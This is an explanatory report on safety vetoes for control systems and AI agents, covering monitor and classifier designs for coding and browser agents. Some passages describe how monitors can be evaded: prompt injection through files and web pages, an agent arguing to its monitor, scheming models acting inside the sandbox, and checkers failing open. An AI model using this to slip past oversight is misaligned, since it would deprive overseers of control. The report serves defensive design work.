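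The simulation had used the same equations as the safety proof, which left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting ten steps ahead removed most of the violations, but only predicting 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 1 m in every configuration. Jäger and colleagues found this margin by trial, so the proof does not cover it. They propose adding the missing effects to the model so that engineers could calculate the margin instead.

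### Handing control back

The backup is usually slower or less capable than the doer, so a useful system returns control to the doer after the danger has passed. But if the checker gave control back as soon as the machine re-entered the recoverable region, the doer might push it straight out again. The two controllers would then alternate rapidly, which wears out motors and can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable on its own.

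One remedy is hysteresis, using a stricter limit for returning control than for taking it away. On the pendulum, the backup takes over when the instability index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. In the car example, a designer might veto acceleration at a gap of 23.8 m but wait until the gap reaches 30 m before letting the doer drive again.

Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup stays in charge. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, combined it with the test for recoverability:

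use the doer if x′ ∈ X and t ≥ t₀ + T; otherwise use the backup

Here x′ is the predicted next state, X is the set of states from which the backup can recover without breaking a safety limit, t is the present time, t₀ is the time the backup took over, and T is the dwell time. To choose T, the researchers simulated the backup about 1.2 million times from different starting points. They set T to 12.45 seconds, the time the slowest recovery took.

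In simulation, this design protected a wheeled robot from a badly trained controller. On a square track, the robot strayed up to 2.75 m from its path with the controller alone. With the checker, the maximum was 0.94 m, just inside the 1 m limit. This was still more than the 0.68 m maximum predicted by the analysis, because the track had sharper turns than the simulations behind that analysis.

The checker also slowed the robot on the square track, where a fully trained controller averaged 0.73 m/s alone and 0.49 m/s with the checker. The backup drove at no more than 0.5 m/s, so each intervention could last for about 6 m of a track whose sides were 7.5 or 10 m long. On a gently curving track, the checker hardly had to intervene and the robot lost almost no speed.

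A fixed dwell time must be long enough for the slowest recovery, even though most are faster. Jäger and colleagues (2026) instead returned control once the robot was close enough to its path and heading. They then had a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drive the real robot along an urban route. Excluding the start and end of the route, the checker intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path.

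They also let the checker choose between two backups, one that could recover from more states and one that recovered faster. This gave the doer more freedom in simulation. But on the real robot, with a ten-step prediction, the robot stayed within the limit with either backup alone and broke it three times with both. The violations happened when the checker switched to the faster backup during a recovery, so switching between backups needs as much care as handing control back to the doer.

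### Correcting the command

Switching can be an overreaction. At a gap of 23.5 m, a Simplex checker responds to a request for acceleration by braking hard, even though it would be safe to hold a steady speed. A safety filter instead chooses the safe command that is closest to the doer's. Engineers often build one with a control barrier function, which measures how much safety margin is left. Several times a second, the filter solves this problem:

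choose u to minimise ‖u − u_doer‖²

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)), with u in U

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the machine's state, for the car its gap and speed.
- u_doer is the doer's command and u is the command that the machine will carry out. The first line makes the difference between them as small as possible.
- h(x) is the control barrier function. It is positive when there is margin to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it.
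- f(x) is how the state changes without any command, and g(x) is how strongly a command affects it.
- ∇h(x) gives the effect of each part of the state on the margin. The whole left-hand side of the condition is therefore the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks.
- α sets how fast the margin may shrink. It is zero when h is zero, so the margin cannot shrink any further at the limit.
- U is the set of commands that the machine can physically carry out.

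For the car, the natural margin is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, h = gap − 0.2v − v²/12. If α simply multiplies h by a constant, the condition at 15 m/s becomes:

15 + 2.7u ≤ αh

At a gap of 23.5 m, h is 1.75 m. With a constant of 10 per second, the right-hand side is 17.5, so u can be at most 0.93 m/s². The filter would reduce the requested acceleration from 2 m/s² to that limit without braking. The earlier stopping calculation allows only 0.91 m/s² because it accounts for the time between checks, which the filter's formula omits. A real design needs a small extra margin to cover the difference.

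The constant determines how early and how gently the filter acts. At 10 per second, the filter starts to reduce this request at about the same gap at which the switch would veto it. At 2 per second, it starts at about 32 m and slows the car more gently.

Filters have drawbacks, which Jäger and colleagues give as reasons for preferring Simplex on small computers. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited motors remains an open problem. Because the filter accounts only for the present moment, it can let the machine reach a state in which no available command satisfies the condition. It may also turn on and off rapidly near the limit. The optimisation is quick to solve when the command enters the equations linearly, as it does for the car, but for other machines it can be hard to guarantee an answer in time.

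Blending the two controllers' commands avoids abrupt changes, but the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command drives the vehicle straight into it.

### Restricting a system that learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding actions that lead to good results. The trials can be dangerous on a real machine. A shield restricts the program to actions that satisfy a formal rule, which engineers check against a model of the machine and its surroundings.

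Consider a cleaning robot that must never run out of power away from its charger. Every action, including waiting, uses one unit of charge. The computer finds the permitted actions by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule, here an empty battery anywhere except at the charger.
2. Mark every state from which all possible actions could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat until there are no new states to mark.
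4. Permit an action only if it cannot lead to a marked state.

If the robot is two squares from the charger with one unit left, every action empties the battery before it gets home, so the computer marks that state too. After enough rounds, the unmarked states are those in which the robot has at least as many units of charge as squares left to travel. If it is three squares away with five units, it may move one square further. With four units, it may wait or go home, but the shield vetoes moving further away. If people or other robots can affect the outcome, the calculation has to cover everything they might do.

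A shield can give a list of permitted actions before the program chooses, or replace a forbidden choice with a permitted one afterward. Replacement works even if engineers cannot change the program. But if the program earns its usual reward when the shield corrects a bad choice, training does not discourage that choice. Designers can add a penalty for each correction, but the program may still be unsafe without the shield.

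The method also needs a model small enough to search. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to mark one by one. Shields therefore suit coarse decisions, such as which room to enter, better than the fine control of a motor.

Designers can also combine shields with switching. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this combination for machines that use large general-purpose AI models to interpret their surroundings or plan. Such a model would not control the machine directly. Along with its output, the machine's perception software would report how certain it was and under what conditions the output was reliable. It would return "unknown" when those conditions failed, and a checker could then treat that result as a reason to slow the machine down.

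### When the checker may use the doer's outputs

A checker that accepts information from the doer may also accept the doer's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby criticised safety layers for this reason, and certification standards generally keep unverifiable outputs out of a car's safety software. But a checker that relies only on its own crude perception stops the car too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out which of the doer's outputs a checker can use without weakening its safety guarantee.

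Their car has a neural network that drives and a checker that looks for obstacles with lidar and ordinary geometry. The checker is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the detection program. Low objects are therefore certain to be detected only at close range, which limits how fast the car can safely go. If the braking car in the earlier example could count on detecting an object only from 20 m, its speed limit would be about 13.8 m/s.

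If a proposed action breaks a constraint, the checker first sends the constraint to the doer, for instance the position of an obstacle the doer missed, and requests a new action. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise the checker overrides the doer and brakes. Chrome's critic lets its planner propose another action in much the same way.

Bansal and colleagues prove that this procedure always selects an action that satisfies the constraints, under three assumptions:

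- The check is sound, so it never passes an action that breaks a constraint, although it may reject harmless ones.
- The car starts in a set of states where the fallback always has a safe action, and taking that action keeps the car within the set.
- The checker operates under the conditions for which its designers verified it. In this case, the sensors must work and the obstacles must not move, although an obstacle moving away from the car does no harm.

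The proof has three cases, because the car can carry out only the first proposal, the revised one or the fallback's action. The car carries out a proposal only if it has passed a sound check, and the fallback's action is safe by assumption.

However, the theorem guarantees only that each action satisfies the constraints. The assumption about staying within the safe set applies to the fallback's actions, not the doer's. If the constraints prohibited only an immediate collision, an approved action could still bring the car too close to stop. Designers must therefore include recoverability in the constraints, as the original Simplex rule does. The procedure also sets no deadline for the second attempt, and at 15 m/s every tenth of a second of replanning uses up 1.5 m of the gap.

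Whether the checker can use one of the doer's outputs depends on how it relates to the function that the checker guards, here obstacle detection:

- It can use an output if neither function feeds into the other. Lane detection qualifies, because the doer does not need lanes to find obstacles or obstacles to find lanes.
- It cannot use anything that feeds into the doer's obstacle detection, because a single fault there could mislead both doer and checker.
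- Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs that depend on the doer's obstacle detection, such as its planned route. These would create a feedback loop that their analysis does not cover.

With lane data, the checker can brake for an obstacle ahead but only ease off the accelerator for one in the next lane. However, using lane data increases the risk of an accident when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose the lane fault alone has a 50% chance of causing an accident, the missed obstacle has a 90% chance if nothing intervenes, and the lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the checker. The formula in the analysis then gives an accident risk of 72.5%, compared with 50% if the checker ignores lanes and 95% with no checker.

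Bansal and colleagues accept this because a car that misjudges its lane is already dangerous, and they exclude such cases from the guarantee. Their argument is weakened by the design of their test car, where one neural network produced both outputs from the same sensors, making the two faults more likely to coincide. Their definition of independence rules out a direct path from one function to the other, but it allows a common source that could corrupt both.

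They tested the design in simulation by making the doer miss a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unguarded network crashed in all ten runs. The new checker and an older one without lane information both prevented every crash, but the car never finished its route because each run ended when it stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car finished one of ten runs with the older checker and seven with the new one. The successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unguarded network.

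The network in these tests could not accept constraints from the checker, so the researchers tried the second-chance procedure separately, with different planning software. The car finished 29 of 39 runs, usually by changing lanes before the checker had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one car, or either direction with moving traffic.

### A veto in service on fighter aircraft

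The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, provides much stronger evidence, since it has protected fighter pilots for more than a decade. The doer here is the pilot, who sometimes flies a working aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness, becoming disoriented or concentrating too hard on something else. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such accidents among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

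The system works on the same principle as the stopping-distance check. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS, predicts its path and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. Air Force Reserve Command says that when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, five times the force of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the recovery begins only at the last instant. An earlier veto would interfere when a fighter pilot has good reason to fly low.

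In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests resembled real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 pull-ups. That is a good result, but it does not quite reach the one in a thousand that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance.

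The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS since 2014. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and so has an interest in the number, but Air Combat Command had already reported four rescues in 2016. A count of rescues cannot give a failure rate because it omits unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

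Auto GCAS has an easier task than a self-driving car's checker because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and one brief manoeuvre deals with most dangers. The system works regardless of what the pilot sees, but it relies on GPS and the map, so a new mast missing from the map would not trigger a recovery. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system. This gives the doer the final say, which none of the robot designs do.

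Auto GCAS has flown on the F-35 since 2019. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. Avoiding other aircraft is harder, since no stored map can show where they will be. The developers of Auto GCAS built a separate system to avoid other aircraft and then combined the two.

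## Building a veto for software agents

No equation predicts what a shell command will do to a company's files the way the laws of motion predict where an aircraft will be in two seconds. But software agents act in separate steps, and the files usually don't change while a checker reads the next command, so the checker can take several seconds. The hard part is judging permission and intent, so the makers of coding and browser agents combine fixed limits with a language model that reviews actions the limits don't settle.

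### One command from proposal to result

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a version-control system. Most projects keep some branches on the programmer's machine and others on a shared server. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this case from its log of internal incidents.

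The command then passes through several stages, whose order varies between products:

1. **Fixed rules.** The program that runs the agent compares the command with lists of forbidden and permitted commands. A match settles the matter, but suppose neither list covers this one.
2. **Sandbox.** Deleting a local branch may be possible inside the sandbox. Reaching the server requires network access, so the agent has to ask to go outside.
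3. **Checker.** A language model compares the command with the programmer's request. It should veto the deletion, because the request was vague, the damage may be permanent, and the programmer may have meant only the local branches.
4. **Result.** The agent receives the denial and a reason where it would otherwise have found the command's output.
5. **Retry.** The agent proposes something safer, such as deleting only local branches, or asks the programmer which ones to remove.

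The reviewer denies few actions. Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person. The reviewer reduced the interruptions to three, a 240-fold drop, which is consistent with OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200. The proportions depend on the work and on the sandbox's settings, and the snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Almost 93% of the actions ran without a human or model considering their purpose, so a badly configured sandbox can allow harm that the reviewer has no chance to stop.

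### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code sorts actions mainly by rule. Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, describes the order as of November 2026. Rules set by the user or the company apply first, and can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. Next, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, where the programmer can inspect and reverse the changes through version control. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and any change outside the project.

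Each of the first two steps needed exceptions. Many users had written allow rules for convenience, and a rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets the agent run any program. Auto mode suspends rules this broad and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests. Even a narrow rule can allow a destructive option its writer did not foresee, so Anthropic also offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this adds some delay.

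Claude Code also keeps a list of protected paths for project files that are more dangerous to edit than they look, including version-control data, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and the agent's own settings. The agent normally needs the classifier's approval to write to these paths, even if an allow rule matches. Otherwise, it could loosen its own restrictions with an ordinary file edit.

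For a few deletions, such as wiping the user's home folder, Claude Code by default asks the user in the terminal instead of relying on the classifier. It denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

The classifier itself is a language model with a long set of instructions. One part describes the trusted environment, which at first contains only the project folder and the servers already linked to it. Companies can add their own domains and storage. Another part lists what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging, or merging a code change that no person has approved. The classifier applies these rules in a fixed order of precedence:

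- A hard denial applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending data to outsiders, and a user who really wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- A soft denial blocks an action unless an exception or the user's explicit request clears it.
- An exception permits a routine action that a soft denial would otherwise catch, such as installing a package that the project already lists.
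- An explicit request clears the remaining soft denials, but only if it names the specific action.

The instruction "clean up the repo" does not authorise an agent to force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action, so the agent cannot treat it as permission to repeat the action later.

The instructions also tell the classifier to judge a command by its effect, not its wording. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the program. It treats several commands joined together as one action.

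To limit the computation this requires, Anthropic split the review into two stages. In the first stage, the model outputs only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model processes the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The two inputs differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

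The second stage can release an action that the first stage blocked, but it cannot catch one that the first stage let through. It therefore removes most of the false blocks but adds a few misses. A designer who copies this arrangement has to make the first stage the stricter one, because no later stage can catch what it misses.

The probe adds warnings to suspicious files and web pages, which gives the agent a chance to ignore hostile instructions before it proposes a command. The classifier acts later, only after the agent has read the hostile text and proposed something.

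### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies more on the sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands there, but it has no network access. When a task requires more access, the agent submits a request, and Auto-review sends it to a model instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox restrictions don't change, and the model reviews only requests that would otherwise have interrupted a person.

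Such requests include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the folder, visits to new websites, and some calls to external tools. The user still grants permission to control other applications on their computer.

The reviewer is another Codex agent with a narrower task. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks before it decides, although OpenAI says it rarely does. At launch it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning time. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at working out what the user wanted, so choosing a modest setting gave up some accuracy. OpenAI publishes the review policy, and companies can replace the part that concerns their own systems.

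The two coding tools treat a file deletion inside the project differently. In Codex, a local command can delete a file in the chosen folder without leaving the sandbox, so the reviewer receives no request. In Claude Code, a shell command that permanently destroys files that existed before the session would normally go to the classifier, which has a rule against it. Anyone who uses Codex this way should keep a backup of the folder. However, Codex's sandbox denies a local command network access regardless of how the agent words it. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which users can run together with auto mode.

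A sandbox that is too tight floods the reviewer with harmless requests. OpenAI advises users to change the sandbox's boundary in that case instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. They might add a scratch folder or permit one exact test command. But Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had gone much further and permitted every command that began with "python", much as Claude Code's users had.

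### Chrome's critic and its limits on websites

A browser agent needs the web, so it cannot work in a sandbox without a network. Chrome instead limits which websites the agent can use. Parker describes two sets of origins (an origin is roughly one site's address). The agent can read sites in the first set, and can read, click and type on sites in the second.

If the user wants to order the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site can be readable and the supermarket's site writable. The user's webmail is in neither set, so even if an instruction hidden in the recipe took over the planner, the browser would stop the planner from opening the mail or sending any. The browser also withholds material embedded from other sites, such as advertisements, from the model if its origin is not in the readable set.

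A separate gating function, which does not read untrusted web pages, decides which sites are relevant to the task. Before the agent can visit a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic must approve it. This follows the separation recommended for the cloud gateway, with a model judging relevance and ordinary code enforcing the answer. The gate also limits the damage if the critic approves a bad click, because the click can affect only a site that has already been approved.

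An agent could also leak information just by opening a page, because a web address can contain private data. Chrome therefore uses a fixed check that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. The agent also needs the user's confirmation before it enters banking, medical and other sensitive sites, which Chrome identifies from a fixed list.

Chrome also runs a prompt-injection detector alongside the planner as a further veto. The detector can prevent actions that stem from content it has classified as an attack, whereas Claude Code's probe only warns the agent.

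Google's first version tracked only the writable sites, so it lacked the full separation between reading and writing. Google said it would adjust the gate after observing real use. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still presented the critic, the limits on sites and human approval as the three main protections.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Chrome's critic covers one product, but Google also sells a checker, called Semantic governance policies, to companies that run their own agents. In *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that the checker is available as a preview.

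The veto takes effect between the agent's program and the language model that directs it. The program sends the model a conversation and a list of tools, and the model replies with a proposed tool call. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a server called Agent Gateway intercepts the reply and passes the proposed call to a policy engine, where a second language model judges it. If the judge approves, the reply reaches the program unchanged. If not, the engine replaces the proposed call with a denial message, so the program has no tool call to run.

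The judge checks each proposed call against what the user asked for and against rules the company has written in ordinary English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. The call must pass both checks. A rule can apply to everything an agent does or to a single tool.

Google illustrates this with a finance department's agent that can search files, send email and delete drafts. A company rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to addresses inside the company. The judge approves an email to the financial controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user did not ask for it, even though no rule mentions deletions.

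Ordinary permissions could not separate these cases, because the agent is allowed to use all of those tools. The judge can, but only from the information it is given. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, recommends including any fact that a rule depends on in the agent's instructions. For example, without the date of the earnings release, the judge cannot determine whether the results are still secret.

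### What each checker may see

A checker needs context to understand a command, but each extra piece of context is another way to mislead it. The designs differ in how much context they give the checker.

| Checker | What it receives | What it does not receive | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | The user's messages, the project's written instructions and most tool calls | The agent's prose and the results of its tools | Neither the agent's arguments nor hostile text in a tool result reaches it directly | It often cannot tell where a name or value came from |
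| Codex's reviewer | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and outputs, and the exact request | The agent's hidden reasoning | It can check a request against what the agent found | Hostile text and the agent's arguments can reach it |
| Chrome's critic | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | Unfiltered web content | A web page cannot address it directly | It lacks the page that gives a click its meaning |

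Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input because an agent can produce persuasive excuses, such as claiming that the user implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. The classifier can often judge a command without either. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier does not receive the file, but it can still block the command because the command sends passwords to an outside address, which the user never requested.

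The classifier does not see the results of commands, which matters more when a command is dangerous only in certain circumstances. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Similarly, if the agent runs a command that reveals a code repository to be public, the classifier may still treat the repository as private.

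Anthropic tested other inputs for the classifier before settling on these. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier do worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its own behaviour. When given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

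These results support leaving the user's messages in. They are weaker evidence against OpenAI's choice, because Anthropic tested only its own classifier, on a small set of its own cases. Codex's reviewer can use tool outputs to check who owns a job before the agent cancels it. It can also recognise that an instruction came from a web page rather than the user, one of the things OpenAI wants it to catch. Whether these benefits outweigh the exposure to hostile text probably depends on how well the model resists it.

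Anthropic has since restored some context in a safer way. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the version-control system for such work and shows the classifier the result. Companies can also use a script to attach their own notes to a tool's result. The classifier gets the facts from a program that the agent did not write, so it does not have to rely on the agent's account. This is the same solution as letting the cloud agent's checker query the cloud provider, and it seems better than choosing between showing the classifier the full transcript and showing it none.

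Claude Code's classifier and agent both read the project's written instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. A programmer can write "never force-push" there once to guide both. But the file often sits in the shared repository, where other people can edit it. Because of this risk, Anthropic does not let the classifier load its own settings from files in the project folder, where a downloaded project could supply its own permissions.

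Chrome's critic gets the least context. Parker argues that this is enough because the critic only has to approve or reject an action. That is convincing when the action is buying a gift card the user never asked for, but less so when a button marked "Continue" also starts a subscription and only the surrounding page discloses it. The page can also influence the critic indirectly, because the planner has read the page and produces the proposal that the metadata describes.

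Google's policy engine uses a wider range of inputs: the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, the list of tools, the company's rules and the proposed calls. This suits rules about business procedure, which often depend on what happened earlier, such as whether someone has already verified an address.

The agent's reasoning can still be useful for safety, because a monitor that reads it could notice a harmful plan even when the proposed command looks innocent. If the model hides its plan but proposes a command that breaks a rule, the veto could catch the command. Anthropic and OpenAI both regard monitoring the reasoning as a complement to the veto.

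### After a denial

Stopping at every veto would make long tasks impractical, so all four designs notify the agent of the refusal and let it continue. Codex returns the reviewer's explanation and instructs the agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only by a "materially safer" route, and otherwise has to stop and ask. Inside OpenAI, the agent found an acceptable route after more than half of denials.

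Claude Code gives a similar instruction, but in most sessions the only reason it now gives is the name of the rule the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". Google's policy engine returns a written explanation, which a company can replace with its own message to users.

A detailed reason for a veto helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it may also help a hijacked agent find a request that will pass. Giving only the name of the rule reveals less, but an agent that does not understand the objection may waste several attempts. The published material includes no comparison of the two, so designers have to choose based on which problem they expect more often.

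Limits on repeated denials reduce the risk from an agent that keeps trying. Claude Code returns to asking the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews in the same turn (the agent's work on one user message). Chrome's planner can hand control back after repeated failures.

This comes to about 30% for 3 attempts and 90% for 20, so the limit on consecutive denials is more useful against an agent that repeats itself. The second limit is for agents that mix blocked requests with harmless ones, because in Codex any outcome other than a denial resets the consecutive count.

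The second limits also behave differently over a long session. Claude Code's total keeps growing until it reaches 20. At the 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's first test, an entirely harmless agent would reach that limit after about 5,000 actions. Codex counts only the last 50 reviews, so occasional false blocks drop out of the count. Its limit of ten denials in those 50 reviews is a rate of 20%, compared with about 1% in OpenAI's snapshot, so an agent that reaches it is behaving very unusually.

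A limit on blocked attempts works only if something happens when the agent reaches it. Claude Code originally ended an unattended session at the limit, because there was nobody to ask. The current documentation says that it blocks the action and lets the agent continue. This prevents a few false blocks from ending a long job, but it also removes the cap on attempts when nobody is watching. Anyone who runs Claude Code unattended on important systems would do well to add their own cap.

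Users can also let the agent retry a blocked action. In Codex, this approval covers one retry of exactly the same action, which the reviewer must assess again. The reviewer receives the user's approval as input, but can still block the action if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

### When the checker gives no answer

When a checker returns no usable verdict, a system that lets the action run fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

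Claude Code fails closed, denying an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. After ten missing verdicts in a row, it can stop the agent's turn. Handoffs between agents are an exception, because a report still arrives when the classifier is unavailable, with a note to verify it. Codex runs a request only after approval, so a timeout leaves the action undone. It reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Otherwise the agent might abandon a good plan because of a slow connection.

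For Google's policies, the customer configures this behaviour. The setup instructions in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* set an option called "failOpen" to false. A dry-run mode, in which the judge records its verdicts but blocks nothing, helps the company find badly worded rules before they disrupt work. The veto takes effect only once the company turns this mode off.

Failing closed helps only with requests that reach the checker. Google's policy engine does not evaluate responses that the model streams, or sends piece by piece. The gateway also forwards to the engine only requests whose address matches a configured pattern. If an administrator omits a provider's address, calls through that provider get no verdict, even if the gateway is set to fail closed. Google Cloud tells administrators to check the gateway's log to confirm that the gateway is calling the engine.

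Failing open matters more for a checker that rarely misses dangerous actions. Suppose a checker is unavailable 1% of the time. A model that misses 11% of dangerous actions when it is running lets through about 10.9% overall if it fails closed and 11.9% if it fails open. A fixed rule that never misses lets through none if it fails closed and 1% if it fails open, so all its failures come from failing open. These figures assume that outages happen at random. If an attacker can cause an outage, a checker that fails open offers no protection during the attack.

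Blocking can also be unsafe, for instance when an agent is halfway through moving a database or has to undo a faulty update. Designers can prepare the recovery command in advance and add a fixed rule that allows it without going through the checker. The rule should permit only that exact command, since the agent can use the rule at any time.

### Model judgement and fixed enforcement

Even a checker that is always available may give different answers to the same question. Sehrawat warns that verdicts from Google's judge "may vary" because they come from a language model, and recommends using it alongside other controls. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems like Auto-review "to become a source of deterministic guarantees". They describe Auto-review as trading determinism for expressivity, the ability to handle situations that no rule anticipates.

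They also say that it is not a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model might submit a request that looks harmless. It might also do its damage inside the sandbox, and better judgement by the reviewer would not prevent this because the reviewer would never receive the action.

A product from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, makes the opposite tradeoff. Its gateway also intercepts an agent's tool calls outside the agent's own code, but it checks them against rules written in Cedar, a formal policy language. A rule can depend on who the user is, which tool the agent is calling and what values it supplies. Administrators can describe a rule in ordinary English, and the system translates it into Cedar. The translation might be wrong, but a person can inspect and test it before the rule takes effect, whereas Google's judge interprets the English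 again for every call.

A formal rule is better than a model for enforcing a $75 limit on refunds, because comparing two numbers takes no judgement and a program will do it the same way every time. But a formal rule cannot establish whether an email reveals unpublished results, or whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" included those on the server. A company could sensibly use both, letting the model refuse a refund that the rule permits but not approve one that the rule forbids.

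The wording of a setting can obscure which kind of protection it provides. Claude Code's hard denials apply regardless of what the user wants, but a language-model classifier has to recognise that an action falls under one. A rule in the separate list of forbidden commands applies before the classifier runs, and the classifier cannot reverse it. Limits stated in the conversation are weaker than either. If the programmer types "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to send code to the server. But it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

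Fixed rules have gaps too. A rule that matches the text of a command gives the same answer every time, but it may match only some of the ways to write the same operation. Anthropic says that its check for catastrophic deletions can miss commands and does not replace a sandbox. An operating system that denies write access to a folder blocks attempts to change the files in it, however the command is written.

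Protection is strongest when the resource itself enforces it. The server that holds the shared branches can refuse to delete the important ones, whatever the agent types or the checker decides. The classifier then only has to judge whether the programmer wanted the other branches deleted, and a wrong answer does much less harm.

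## Setting thresholds and combining several vetoes

A server that refuses to delete important branches and a classifier that reads the programmer's request can both veto the same command. Adding a veto changes how often harmful actions get through and how often safe ones are blocked, often lowering one rate while raising the other. The effect depends on whether one objection is enough to block an action or several checkers have to agree.

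### One objection or several

Suppose two checkers review every action and their mistakes are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. Call their miss rates m₁ and m₂ and their false-block rates f₁ and f₂. If either checker can veto, a dangerous action gets through only when both miss it, but a harmless action runs only when both allow it:

miss rate = m₁ × m₂

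false-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If both must object before the system blocks anything, the two formulas trade places:

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

false-block rate = f₁ × f₂

Each further checker adds a factor. A two-out-of-three vote lies between these extremes. If all three checkers have the same error rate r, the chance that at least two of them are wrong about the same action is

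3r²(1 − r) + r³ = 3r² − 2r³

This formula works for both misses and false blocks. The table applies all three rules to checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 2% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 2% |
| Two checkers, either can veto | 1% | 4.0% |
| Three checkers, any can veto | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Three checkers, two must agree | 2.8% | 0.12% |
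| Two checkers, both must agree | 19% | 0.04% |
| Three checkers, all must agree | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

A two-out-of-three vote can reduce both missed dangerous actions and wrongly blocked safe ones, but it needs three reviews for every action. It works only when each checker is right more often than wrong. Three checkers that each miss 75% of dangerous actions will miss 84% if two of them must agree to block an action. The votes also have to be independent, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority voting among language models helps little because their errors tend to coincide.

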